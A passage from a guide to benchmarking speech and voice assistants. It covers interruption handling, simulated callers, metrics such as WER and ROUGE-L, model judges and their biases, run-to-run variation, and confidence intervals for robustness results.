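A speech model can treat another person's request as the user's own. *Still Between Us?* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks which company developed the Xbox. Someone else cuts in, "No, ask who made the PlayStation instead." Kimi-Audio, an open model, answered only the PlayStation question, as though the user had changed their mind.

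The example illustrates what the TPI-Test benchmark measures. Its requests come from a large collection of voice-assistant queries. A language model wrote an interruption for each, following one of 26 scenarios, such as correcting a birthday, objecting to a pizza order or asking about a lost shirt. A speech engine then read the two parts in different voices, usually with about half a second of overlap. The final set has about 2,000 recordings, all of which a recogniser transcribed without error.

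Human raters scored the samples' realism from 1 to 3 and found the written scenarios slightly more realistic than the recordings, with averages of 2.87 and 2.63. Requiring a perfect transcript also removes the muddled overlaps that make real interruptions hard to follow.

Janus-Test, the companion to TPI-Test, compares how models respond to the same words spoken by one person and by two. Lee and colleagues picked exchanges that one person could plausibly have said alone and rendered both parts in the first speaker's voice. If the user says "No, ask who made the PlayStation instead", the model should answer that question, but if a stranger says it, the model should at least check with the user.

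The "handles interruption" column below gives the share of TPI-Test replies that followed the researchers' policy of ignoring irrelevant remarks and offering useful ones to the user for confirmation. "False alarm" is the share of Janus-Test replies that treated one speaker as two. The last three rows are versions of Qwen2.5-Omni that the researchers trained on different data.

| Model | Handles interruption | False alarm | Difference |
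|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio | 21% | 9% | 12 points |
| Qwen3-Omni | 19% | 1% | 18 points |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 24% | 12% | 12 points |
| Trained on interruptions | 82% | 86% | −4 points |
| Also trained on ordinary requests | 82% | 67% | 15 points |
| Also trained on same-voice copies | 83% | 16% | 67 points |

Training on interruptions alone appears to work on TPI-Test, but Janus-Test shows that the model had learned to recognise interrupting phrases rather than a change of voice. It improved on both tests only after training on recordings in which one person spoke both parts. A benchmark with interruptions but no same-voice control would have given these three versions almost equal scores.

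The low scores for existing models are harder to interpret because those models weren't trained on the researchers' policy. Explicit instructions about the second speaker raised Qwen2.5-Omni's score from 24% to 37%, but much of the gain came from ignoring the second speaker indiscriminately. GPT-4o-audio averaged 4.06 out of 5 on a separate helpfulness rating, close to the fully trained model's 4.16, so its replies were often useful even when they broke the policy. Its replies were also nearly identical whether one or two people were speaking, which is better evidence than the low scores that it made little use of the change of voice.

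The researchers also collected 100 clips of real speakers from meetings, *Friends* and their own re-enactments. On these clips, the fully trained model followed the policy 60% of the time, compared with 17% for the untrained one. The fully trained model had scored 83% on synthetic speech. In all of these tests, the model replied only after the recording finished, so the results don't show whether an assistant would stop talking when somebody interrupts it.

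### Following a mistake through four turns

A designer can measure lasting damage by altering one turn and keeping the user's other turns fixed. The first line in this example comes from MELD. The rest are invented, because in the original scene the character's friends answer her, not an assistant.

| Turn | What the caller says | What the reply should contain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Chris says they're closing down the bar." | A suitable reaction |
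| 2 | "My sister's party there is on the fifteenth. Can you note that down?" | The fifteenth |
| 3 | "The fifteenth is a Saturday, so everyone can come." | Nothing that contradicts the date |
| 4 | "What date should I give the next place I call?" | The fifteenth |

In the altered version, a car horn sounds during "fifteenth" in turn two, quietly enough that listeners can still make out the date. The model's own replies stay in the history. Turn three repeats the date, which gives the model a chance to detect any earlier mistake. This turn makes sense whether the model noted the right date, noted the wrong one or asked for a repeat.

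Suppose that the designer builds 100 dialogues like this and gets these results for the altered versions:

| | Fourth reply right | Fourth reply wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Second reply right | 62 | 3 |
| Second reply wrong | 21 | 14 |

The model recovers from 21 of the 35 immediate failures, and the other 14 are lasting failures. The only other wrong cases are three in which the model notes the right date but later gives a different one.

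The clean versions are again the control. If the model gets the second reply wrong in 5 of them and the fourth wrong in 4, the horn adds 30 failures at turn two but only 13 at turn four ($17-4$). A single-line test would show the 30 added failures but not the later recovery.

The recovery rate, 21 out of 35, is a poor way to rank models, because a model that fails only when the horn is hardest to hear through may recover less often than one that also fails on easy cases. Comparing the number of wrong final replies across all 100 dialogues is fairer.

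A simulated caller who reacts would change the result. If the model replies with "the fifth", she might say, "No, the fifteenth." Suppose the model now recovers in 29 of the 35 cases. The final errors drop from 17 to 9, and if the clean figure stays at 4, the lasting damage falls from 13 to 5. The model is no better at recognizing speech over the horn, but the caller's corrections have fixed more of its mistakes.

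The caller's reactions can also make an agent's mistake worse. In the jigsaw call, the caller changed the subject when the agent went silent, so one missed reply led to a lost order. Her reactions differ from run to run, so the clean and altered conversations may soon diverge. Running the same dialogues with both fixed and live callers would show how much of the difference comes from those reactions.

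### What live callers reveal

τ-Voice uses a language model to write the caller's words and a synthetic voice to speak them. The simulation advances in steps of a fifth of a second, and both sides can talk at once. A call succeeds if the shop's, airline's or phone company's database ends in the right state and the agent has told the caller what it should.

For the 114 retail tasks, Ray and colleagues added each kind of difficulty separately and then combined them. All conditions, including the clean one, used telephone-quality audio. The noise condition also had dropped fragments and muffling, and the turn-taking condition included interruptions, coughs and remarks to other people. These are the shares of tasks completed:

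| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| Noise only | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| Accents only | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| Turn-taking only | 33% | 57% | 52% |
| All combined | 30% | 45% | 39% |

Turn-taking lowered the scores of Google's and OpenAI's agents more than noise did, and a benchmark that tests each line separately would miss this effect. The effects are also not additive, since xAI's agent lost 18 points with accents alone but only 10 with all the conditions combined.

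Some of these differences may be due to chance. OpenAI's average over two clean runs was 67.5%, so the second run must have scored about 64%, 7 points below the first. That gap is larger than the noise effects of 2 to 4 points. The drop from clean to combined conditions is better supported, since it was statistically significant for all three agents across two runs.

The accent condition changed the callers' personalities as well as their accents. One of its five callers was a distracted man whose voice was meant to sound far away, while the clean condition used two other Americans. Bogavelli and colleagues point out this problem, but they also had to use a different voice for the French accent in EVA-Bench, so an unusual voice could account for part of that accent's effect.

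EVA-Bench alters only the simulated caller. The researchers tested 12 voice agents on 90 of its 213 scenarios with a French-accented caller, coffee-shop noise, or both. The clean figures below are averages over all 213 scenarios, while the losses are measured on the smaller set:

| System type | Clean task completion | Accent | Noise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven cascades | 51% | −10 points | −10 points | −19 points |
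| Three direct speech-to-speech models | 52% | No significant loss | −4 points | Within 5 points |

The other two systems combined direct audio input with separate text-to-speech. The cascades had larger losses here, whereas Billa found that a strong cascade coped better with noise. The tasks may explain the difference. A recogniser can miss a word and still leave enough text to judge whether a remark is positive, but one wrong character in a booking code can make the whole call fail. Across the seven cascades, average accuracy in transcribing names, dates and codes had a correlation of 0.93 with task completion. Seven systems are too few to prove the cause, and some cascades had much smaller losses than others.

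Ray and colleagues examined 91 failed calls and found that agents often misheard names and email addresses, even when the caller spelled them out. Agents needed these details to find the caller's account, and could do nothing further without it.

Annotators blamed the simulated caller for the first critical error in 14 of those 91 calls. τ-Voice's caller also reads a transcript of the agent's speech, so it never mishears the agent. It has a perfect memory and more patience than real callers, which probably makes recovery look easier than it is.

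EVA-Bench automatically checks whether callers stray from their instructions and reruns the conversations in which they do. This affected 12% of trials in a sample of four systems. Rerunning these conversations is sensible, but it could hide an agent's failures if its confusing replies caused the caller to stray. A designer should publish the rerun rate for each agent and condition, and have people read some of the discarded calls.

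Even with a well-behaved caller, one conversation per scenario isn't enough, because results vary between attempts. GPT-Realtime-1.5 met EVA-Bench's accuracy standard in 47% of clean trials. It met the standard at least once in five attempts for 71% of scenarios, but its estimated chance of meeting it five times in a row averaged 28%.

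## Scoring replies and separating damage from ordinary variation

In τ-Voice, software can check whether the shop's database ended up with the right orders. A remark such as "They didn't take any of my suggestions" has many good replies, so a designer can't check them that way. Yang and colleagues scored CAA's replies in three ways. Software compared the wording of the clean reply (the reply to the clean rendering) with that of each altered reply, GPT-4o rated the replies from 1 to 5, and five university students rated them too. All three methods used transcripts, so none measured how a spoken reply sounded.

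### Comparing the wording of two replies

In speech recognition, WER counts errors against the words that the speaker said. CAA uses the clean reply as the reference text instead. If the clean reply has $N$ words, and turning it into the altered reply takes at least $S$ substitutions, $D$ deletions and $I$ insertions, then

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S+D+I}{N}.$$

ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that occurs in both replies in the same order, with or without other words in between. If that series has $\ell$ words and the replies have $m$ and $n$ words, the usual formula is

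$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2\ell}{m+n},$$

which is 1 for identical replies and 0 for replies with no words in common. For cosine similarity, software converts each reply into a vector that represents its meaning. With vectors $u$ and $v$, the similarity is $u\cdot v/(\|u\|\,\|v\|)$, which is close to 1 when the meanings are close.

Suppose a model replies to the clean line about suggestions with "That must be really frustrating." When a car horn sounds in the background, it says, "That sounds frustrating. Did they say why they turned your ideas down?" Both replies are good, and some people would prefer the one with the question. But the shortest edit from the first reply to the second keeps only "That" and needs four substitutions and seven insertions. Dividing these 11 edits by the five words in the clean reply gives a WER of $11/5 = 2.2$. ROUGE-L is $4/17$, or about 0.24, because the replies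 share only "That" and "frustrating". If the two replies were swapped, the WER would be $11/12$, or about 0.92.

A blank reply has a WER of 1 because it deletes every word of the reference. GPT-4o's average WER ranged from 1.07 to 1.36 across CAA's eight altered conditions, so a model that always gave blank replies would have scored better on this measure.

WER and ROUGE-L can also give opposite results. SpeechGPT's WER was 1.79 with changed words and 1.29 with human noise, which suggests that the noise did less damage. But its ROUGE-L was 0.17 with changed words and 0.10 with human noise, which suggests that the noise did more. A change in reply length could produce this result without any change in quality.

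### When repeating a poor reply scores well

These are the published averages for two models when CAA's designers changed the words:

| Measure | GPT-4o | SALMONN |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L between clean and altered replies | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Cosine similarity between clean and altered replies | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Coherence of the altered reply, from 1 to 5 | 3.94 | 1.98 |

SALMONN looks far more robust on the two similarity measures, yet its replies were much worse. In the paper's examples, SALMONN simply repeated the user's sentence, "It just doesn't matter how I feel", and did the same when "just" was changed to "simply". The two replies share six of their seven words, which gives a ROUGE-L of 0.86, but neither answers the speaker. GPT-4o responded sympathetically both times but in different words.

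Damage can even raise the similarity score. SALMONN's ROUGE-L was higher with natural noise than with changed words (0.68 compared with 0.63), but its coherence was lower (1.48 compared with 1.98).

Similarity is still useful for finding pairs that a person should read, because a pair with a very low score may contain a misunderstanding. But similarity can't show whether the altered reply is worse, so it shouldn't count toward a model's overall score.

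### Four ratings from GPT-4o

The judge, GPT-4o, received the transcript of the original line, the clean reply and the altered replies together. It gave four ratings:

- No-attack coherence: how well the clean reply answers the line.
- Attack coherence: how well the altered reply answers it.
- Attack correlation: how closely the altered reply matches the clean one.
- Linguistic robustness: whether the altered reply is grammatical and flows logically.

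Attack correlation has the same weakness as ROUGE-L, since a model can score well on either by being consistently wrong. The coherence ratings are more useful. The judge must mark down any reply that only repeats the user's words, which probably explains SALMONN's low scores.

Yang and colleagues added a rule that makes the ratings harder to interpret. If the clean reply gets a 1 for coherence, every altered reply to that line automatically gets a 1 on the other three ratings. One clean reply that happens to be incoherent can therefore make five altered replies to a MELD line count as failures, however good they are.

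Suppose a model's clean reply fails on 20 of 100 lines, and its altered replies to those 20 lines would average 3.5 if rated on their own. The rule reduces those ratings to 1, which lowers the altered average for all 100 lines by half a point ($0.2 \times 2.5$). Some of SpeechGPT's low grammar ratings may come from this rule, because its clean replies were often irrelevant. A designer should rate each reply separately and leave out the rule.

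### Whether GPT-4o was the most resilient model

Yang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o had "the highest level of resilience". That depends on whether resilience means giving good replies under attack or losing little quality. Let $q_c$ and $q_a$ be a model's average coherence for clean and altered speech. The loss is $q_c - q_a$, and the share of quality that the model keeps is

$$\frac{q_a-1}{q_c-1}.$$

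The formula subtracts 1 because that is the lowest possible rating. Without the subtraction, a model whose replies all dropped to a rating of 1 would appear to keep 47% of its quality if it started at SALMONN's 2.13, but 22% if it started at GPT-4o's 4.45.

The table applies both measures to the judge's published ratings. The averages give equal weight to each of the eight alterations.

| Model | Clean | All alterations | Loss | Share kept | Ultrasound only | Share kept with ultrasound |
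|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT | 2.39 | 1.44 | 0.95 | 32% | 1.86 | 62% |
| SALMONN | 2.13 | 1.80 | 0.33 | 71% | 1.82 | 73% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 3.46 | 2.69 | 0.77 | 69% | 3.04 | 83% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 3.50 | 3.03 | 0.47 | 81% | 3.31 | 92% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.58 | 3.03 | 0.55 | 79% | 2.95 | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 4.45 | 3.42 | 1.03 | 70% | 2.70 | 49% |

GPT-4o gave the best replies on average, but it also lost the most quality. SALMONN lost the least, mainly because its ratings were low to begin with. LLaMA-Omni kept the largest share of its original quality. With ultrasound, GPT-4o's rating fell from 4.45 to 2.70, below those of three other models, while LLaMA-Omni's fell only from 3.50 to 3.31.

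The students' ratings support part of this. They rated replies to the two inaudible tones together, and LLaMA-Omni scored 3.15 while GPT-4o scored 3.08, although GPT-4o had started more than half a point ahead.

A company choosing a voice assistant would care most about the absolute scores, because they measure the quality of the replies its customers hear. A researcher studying robustness also needs the losses. Reporting all three numbers for each condition takes little space and keeps the ranking from depending on only one of them.

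As with the tone files, the clean and ultrasonic averages cover different lines, since only 180 of the 360 have an ultrasonic version. This mismatch can't fully explain GPT-4o's drop. Even if it had scored a perfect 5 on the other 180 clean lines, its clean average on the lines with ultrasonic versions would have been 3.90, still 1.20 points above its ultrasonic average. The choice of lines could matter a great deal for many of the smaller differences in the table.

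The prompts also differed between models. SpeechGPT and Qwen2-Audio received only the audio. SALMONN and LLaMA-Omni were prompted to answer the questions in the user's speech, although many of the lines aren't questions. Gemini and GPT-4o were prompted to reply to the speaker based on the audio. Some of the differences between models may therefore come from the prompts.

### Measuring ordinary variation

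A repeat baseline shows how far GPT-4o's low similarity scores reflect ordinary variation in its phrasing.

Let $d(r,r')$ be the difference between two replies, such as 1 minus their cosine similarity. With $K$ replies $r_1,\dots,r_K$ to the clean file and $K$ replies $r'_1,\dots,r'_K$ to the altered file, the ordinary variation is

$$D_0=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}d(r_i,r_j),$$

and the difference between clean and altered replies is

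$$D_a=\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i,j}d(r_i,r'_j).$$

The extra difference due to the alteration is $D_a-D_0$.

CAA has no such baseline in its main text or appendix. To see why it matters, take the published similarities for changed words and add invented baselines. SALMONN tends to repeat the user's sentence, so suppose that its replies to the same clean file are almost identical:

| | GPT-4o | SALMONN |
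|---|---|---|
| Clean compared with altered (published) | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Clean compared with clean (invented) | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| Extra difference due to the changed words | 0.03 | 0.29 |

Once these baselines are subtracted, the new wording has almost no effect on GPT-4o's replies and a large effect on SALMONN's, although SALMONN seemed the more consistent model before the subtraction.

Coherence ratings need repeats for a different reason. Ordinary variation always makes two replies look less alike, which inflates every measure of difference, but it can push a coherence rating either up or down, so its effect on ratings tends to cancel out over many lines. If the designer looks only at lines where the clean reply was good, though, regression to the mean will tend to make the second reply score lower even without any damage, as in the pushback tests.

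Suppose a model gives a good reply to 90 of 100 clean lines. When the designer submits the same files again, six of those 90 replies are bad and six of the ten earlier failures are now good, so the total is still 90. With a car horn added, 21 of the original 90 fail and three of the ten earlier failures recover, for a total of 72. Six of the 21 failures would be expected without the horn, so the horn accounts for about 15. The total drops by 18 because recoveries also fell from six to three.

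An attack that makes several attempts needs to be compared with a control that makes the same number. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tested a method that searches for rewordings of maths problems that make text models fail. The researchers also submitted each original problem as many times as the method had tried rewordings of it. Repetition alone raised the number of failures, but the rewordings raised it further. The researchers then ran each successful rewording five more times, and the models kept failing at a high rate. Rerunning apparent failures this way would also suit a speech benchmark.

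### Decoding settings and services that change

At temperature 0, a model should always choose the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding. CAA's paper doesn't give the temperature or any other decoding setting for the six models.

A temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical replies from a commercial service. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), a study on finding patient details in medical notes, gives two reasons. The processors can add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the rounding, and the service may send repeats of a request to different hardware. One changed token can alter everything that follows it.

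The size of this effect varies widely between tasks. *Beyond BLEU* (2026), a paper on evaluating sign-language translation, found that greedy steps returned identical text in at least 98% of repeated calls, while a step that mixed greedy decoding with random sampling did so in only about 60%. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 11.5% of 980 programming tasks changed between pass and fail across two runs at temperature 0. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) ran the same exam five times with each model and prompt, and total scores varied by at most 1.6 points. Many answers can change while the total stays steady, because gains and losses cancel out.

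Results can vary much more with speech input. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) reran the transcription of some oral-history recordings. The results barely changed for some of them, but on two others, Gemini's WER ranged from 39% to 525% across attempts with the same audio and prompt. With only one attempt per file, such a recording could be scored as either a success or a severe failure.

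At temperature 0, repeated clean replies can be almost identical, so $D_0$ is close to zero and even a trivial change in the input can look harmful. For example, making a file 1 dB louder might lead the model to choose a different but equally good opening word, and the rest of the reply would then differ too. The designer therefore also needs replies to a harmless change, such as a second reading of the same sentence in the same voice.

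*Compared to What?* (2026) uses both kinds of baseline in tests of text models that give medical triage advice. Some changes to the patient's message affected the advice more than repeated sampling did, but no more than a simple paraphrase did. With only the repeat baseline, the researchers would have concluded that those changes had a specific effect. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) similarly uses five reruns and four rewordings of the same 150 tasks. It treats the variation at temperature 0 as a minimum, since users often get a higher temperature.

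A benchmark for voice products should repeat its tests at the settings customers get, and add a run at temperature 0 if the service allows it. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) suggests about ten runs or more for a baseline. If that costs too much for every file, the designer can run a random subset ten times and the rest less often.

If the clean files go to a commercial model in March and the noisy ones in May, the measured damage will include the effect of any update in between. Submitting clean and altered files in random order spreads that effect over both. The designer should also log the date and model version of every call, and resubmit some clean files at the end to see whether the service has changed.

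### How far to trust a model judge

A benchmark with 1,680 files, six models and five runs each would produce 50,400 replies. People can't read all of those at a reasonable cost, so most designers use a model judge. CAA allows a rough check on one, because GPT-4o and the students both rated coherence:

| Model | Clean, GPT-4o as judge | Clean, students | Loss with audible noise, GPT-4o as judge | Loss with audible noise, students |
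|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT | 2.39 | 2.52 | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| SALMONN | 2.13 | 2.04 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 3.46 | 3.82 | 0.93 | 1.48 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 3.50 | 3.75 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.58 | 3.92 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 4.45 | 4.33 | 1.47 | 1.06 |

GPT-4o rated its own clean replies slightly higher than the students did, and it rated the clean replies of four of the other five models lower than the students did. Its lead over Gemini was 0.87 points in its own ratings and 0.41 in the students'. This fits a known tendency of model judges to give higher ratings to replies from their own model family. The evidence is mixed, though, because GPT-4o rated its own replies under audible noise lower than the students did (2.98 compared with 3.27).

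The choice of rater also changes which model appears more fragile. Noise hurt GPT-4o more than Qwen2-Audio in the judge's ratings, but it hurt Qwen2-Audio more in the students' ratings. Five students are too few to settle the question, and the paper doesn't report how well they agreed.

A simple precaution is to bar the tested models from judging, as *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) does in its test of spoken dialogue. It compared six text models with people on 1,712 judgements of whether a reply met a specific written requirement, and found high agreement, with kappas from 0.77 to 0.87. The best judge, o4 Mini, could still favour the style of GPT-4o Audio Preview, which produced some of the replies, because OpenAI made both models.

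Those judges probably did so well partly because they answered narrow questions. "Does the reply mention that the booking is for Thursday?" depends less on a judge's taste than "How coherent is this reply from 1 to 5?" A designer can write two or three such requirements for each line. For example, any good reply to "They didn't take any of my suggestions" would recognise that someone rejected the speaker's ideas, so that could be one requirement.

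Judges may also favor wordier replies. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested models that judge speech quality, using pairs of recordings with the same meaning, one worded concisely and the other more fully. Five judges preferred the fuller version 71% of the time on average, counting ties as half, compared with 55% for human listeners. Adding silence or repeating the concise sentence didn't have this effect, so the judges were responding to the extra wording and not just to duration. Fuller wording had no consistent advantage when judges scored each clip separately, which is not quite how CAA's judge works.

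The same judges favoured a clip over an identical one that was 6 dB quieter. People did too, so comparing the judges with human listeners wouldn't have exposed this bias. Anyone who plays spoken replies to a judge should equalise their loudness first. Asking the judge to explain its choice offers little protection, because Huo and colleagues found that the explanations rarely mentioned the feature that had changed the result.

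### Judges that read and judges that listen

A judge that reads only transcripts can't tell whether a voice was mocking, garbled or too quiet. Its scores also depend on how accurate the transcripts are. *C3* (2025), a benchmark of English and Chinese dialogue, uses Whisper to transcribe Moshi's replies because Moshi doesn't supply text, so a recognition error could lower Moshi's score.

In WavBench, Li and colleagues use Gemini 3 Pro to score the content of each reply from a transcript and its style from the audio. In single-turn dialogues where the user's voice held an unstated cue, Step-Audio-2 had the highest style score of five models (3.50 out of 10) and the lowest content score (1.12), which an average of the two would have hidden.

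Giving the judge audio doesn't ensure that it uses the speaker's tone. Miller and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro could match two replies to two readings of the same sentence 91.0% of the time when it heard both readings and was prompted to attend to emotion. With the same prompt but one reading at a time, it chose the right reply only 65.3% of the time. On items where Gemini named the emotion correctly and could pick the right reply from a written description of it, it chose wrongly from the audio 26% of the time, so some of the failures weren't due to mishearing the emotion.

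The designer of a tone test already knows which emotion listeners heard in each file, so they can give it to the judge as text. *ParaS2S* found that audio models tended to guess the tone from the words, so it took a similar approach, training a model to describe the sound in text and having a text model score the match.

For noise tests, the judge should get only the user's words and the reply. If it heard the altered recording, it might mark down a good reply because the conversation sounds unpleasant.

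### Checking the judge against people

High agreement with people can be misleading if nearly every reply gets the same score. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemini models with three human raters on 209 recordings from a customer-support agent. Both the models and the raters scored delivery and sound quality, not whether the replies made sense. On accent handling, Gemini 2.5 Flash came within one point of the human average on 92.3% of recordings. But the human scores averaged 4.88 out of 5, so a judge that gave everything a 5 would have done about as well. The correlation between Gemini and the raters was only 0.04, and the raters hardly agreed with one another either (0.08).

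Deliberately damaging the audio gave a better test. When the researchers clipped the audio, the human raters lowered their clarity scores for all eight clips. Gemini did not lower its clarity score for any of them, though it gave four of them lower scores for the naturalness of the voice. A newer judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ranked recordings about as well as the older one but gave markedly lower scores on several qualities. Sayyad and colleagues therefore recommend checking the scores again whenever the judge changes.

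The agreement figures in RW-Voice-EQ are little help in scoring spoken replies, because Ayllon and colleagues measured them on synthetic speech quality and left the judging of replies to future work. *C3* is more relevant because it compared model judges with three experts who marked replies as right or wrong, and it reports that the results support the model judges. The replies came from GPT-4o-Audio-Preview, so the finding may not extend to weaker models that fail in more unusual ways.

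*MTalk-Bench* (2025) is more pessimistic about audio judges, but its measure of agreement makes them look worse than they may be. If people prefer model X to model Y in a share $p_H$ of comparisons, and the judge does so in a share $p_L$, the measure is

$$p_H\,p_L+(1-p_H)(1-p_L).$$

This formula treats people's choices and the judge's choices as independent. If both prefer X 60% of the time and agree on every item, true agreement is 100%, but the formula gives 52%. To reach the study's 75% threshold, both would have to prefer the same model about 85% of the time. Comparing the choices item by item avoids this problem.

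For a robustness benchmark, the judge has to measure the loss correctly, which is a stricter requirement than ranking good replies above bad ones. Let $b_c$ and $b_a$ be the judge's average rating minus the human average, for clean and altered replies. Then

$$\text{loss measured by the judge}=\text{loss measured by people}+(b_c-b_a).$$

A judge that always scores replies half a point too high doesn't change the measured loss, because the error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. For GPT-4o under audible noise in CAA, $b_c$ is $+0.12$ and $b_a$ is $-0.29$. If the students' scores were right, the judge overstated that loss by 0.41 points and understated the loss for Qwen2-Audio by 0.55.

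To estimate these errors, three or more people should rate a few hundred replies without knowing which model or condition produced them. The sample should include every model and alteration, along with refusals and blank replies. For some lines, it should include several replies from the same model. *WavAlign* (2026), a paper on training spoken dialogue models, collected eight answers to each prompt and tested whether judges ranked them in the same order as people did. That is harder than ranking replies to different prompts, where a judge can do well by recognising which prompts are easy.

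### A scoring sheet

The judge or rater should first assign each reply to one outcome, before giving any rating from 1 to 5:

| Entry | What to record |
|---|---|
| Clean success | Whether the clean reply suits the line, for each run |
| Altered success | Whether the altered reply suits the words and tone that the model received, for each run |
| Appropriate change | For an invariance test, whether the facts and advice stay the same; for a sensitivity test, whether the reply fits the new words or tone |
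| Refusal | Whether the model declines to answer a harmless line |
| Invalid output | Whether the reply is blank, cut off, unintelligible or an error message |

A reply that only repeats the user's sentence is valid but unsuccessful. So is a reply that asks the user to repeat words that listeners could understand, though the designer may want to count these requests separately.

Refusals should be recorded separately because they can be mistaken for poor hearing. GPT-4o's average on the 180 ultrasonic files would have been the published 2.70 if about half its replies had been refusals like its apology about identifying speakers, each scored 1, and the rest had been as good as its clean replies. Its grammar rating of 4.78 also suggests fluent refusals or requests rather than blank output. The paper doesn't report how many replies were refusals, so this is a guess, but someone with the replies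 could check it in an hour.

Suppose that a designer submits 100 lines five times each and gets these counts:

| Outcome | Clean | Ultrasound |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable reply | 440 | 300 |
| Unsuitable reply | 45 | 50 |
| Refusal | 5 | 120 |
| Invalid output | 10 | 30 |

The success rate falls from 88% to 60%. Of the 140 lost successes, 115 correspond to extra refusals, a pattern that an average coherence rating would not show. The developer should therefore check the refusal rules before trying to improve the model's speech recognition.

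Leaving invalid outputs out of the total can hide damage completely. For example, a model might give 80 good replies and 20 bad ones to 100 clean files, then 56 good replies, 14 bad ones and 30 blanks to 100 noisy files. Its success rate among valid replies is 80% both times, but its success rate among all files falls from 80% to 56%.

Jing and Laban excluded invalid answers from their emotion tests but published how often they occurred. On MELD, none of gpt-audio-1.5's answers were invalid when it had only the transcript, but 5.5% were when it also had the audio. Counting invalid answers as wrong would therefore lower its accuracy only in the condition with audio.

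An outage at the company's servers is different because it has nothing to do with the recording. After a connection error, the designer should resubmit the file, up to a fixed limit, and log every attempt. A blank reply without an error message counts as a failure, as does an error that keeps occurring for the altered file but not for its clean version.

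## How many samples each comparison needs

CAA contains 1,680 files, but none of its comparisons covers more than 360 lines, and several cover only 120. The precision of a result depends on the number of lines compared, not on the total number of files. Before choosing a total, the designer should therefore write down each comparison, such as "failures with a car horn compared with failures on the clean rendering, for lines from MELD".

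### The precision of CAA's results

Suppose that a model gives a bad reply to a share $\hat p$ of $n$ lines. A different set of $n$ lines of the same kind would give a slightly different share. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many such sets, it would contain the true failure rate 95% of the time. The usual formula is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

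The table applies it to CAA, assuming a failure rate of 20%:

| Result to report | Lines | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Changed words | 360 | ±4 points |
| One inaudible tone | 180 | ±6 points |
| Opposite tone, opposite music, or one type of audible noise | 120 | ±7 points |
| One type of audible noise, lines from one corpus | 40 | ±12 points |

Halving a margin takes four times as many lines.

Yang and colleagues publish average ratings without error bars. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, an average over 120 lines has a margin of error of about 0.18, and the difference between two separate groups of 120 has a margin of about 0.25. Gemini's coherence was 3.21 with industrial noise and 3.10 with human noise, so chance could easily explain that gap. GPT-4o's fall from 4.45 to 2.70 with ultrasound is too large to be chance. Even the largest possible standard deviation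 for ratings from 1 to 5, about 2 points, would give the lower average a margin of about 0.36.

The usual formula breaks down for small groups. If CAA contains six lines labelled as fear and a model fails on none of them, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if six lines had proved that the model never fails. The Wilson interval avoids this. With $z = 1.96$, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

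For no failures in six lines, the interval runs from 0 to 39%. For eight failures in 40, it runs from 10 to 35%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested both kinds of interval on simulated benchmarks whose true scores they knew. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. They recommend Wilson intervals or a simple Bayesian alternative, and they point out that the usual formula isn't justified for small subsets, even when the whole benchmark is large.

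### Comparing each line with itself

Each altered file in CAA has a clean version of the same line, so a designer can count how many replies got worse and how many got better. Suppose that 120 lines give these results with a car horn:

| | Good reply with the horn | Bad reply with the horn |
|---|---|---|
| Good clean reply | 81 | 15 |
| Bad clean reply | 5 | 19 |

Adding the horn turns 15 good replies bad and five bad replies good, a net loss of 10 out of 120, or 8.3 percentage points. The other 100 lines don't show the direction of the effect, because their result is the same with or without the horn.

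McNemar's test uses only the 20 lines that changed. If the horn had no effect, each would be as likely to get better as to get worse, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5, in either direction, is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{20}{k}\frac{1}{2^{20}} \approx 0.041.$$

By the common 5% standard, this is just enough to count as a real effect. Its size is much less certain. With $b$ broken and $c$ repaired replies, the standard error of the net loss is

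$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}},$$

which is 3.6 points here. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 1 to 15 points, so the horn might be a minor nuisance or a serious problem.

Comparing each line's clean and noisy results is more informative than treating the results as two unrelated groups. Some lines are hard with or without the horn, and comparing each line with itself removes that difficulty from the comparison. A standard test for separate groups doesn't use this pairing, and gives a $p$ of about 0.13 for the failure rates of 20% and 28%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing for comparing two models on the same questions. For ratings from 1 to 5, the designer subtracts the altered version's rating from the clean version's for each line and calculates the standard error of those differences.

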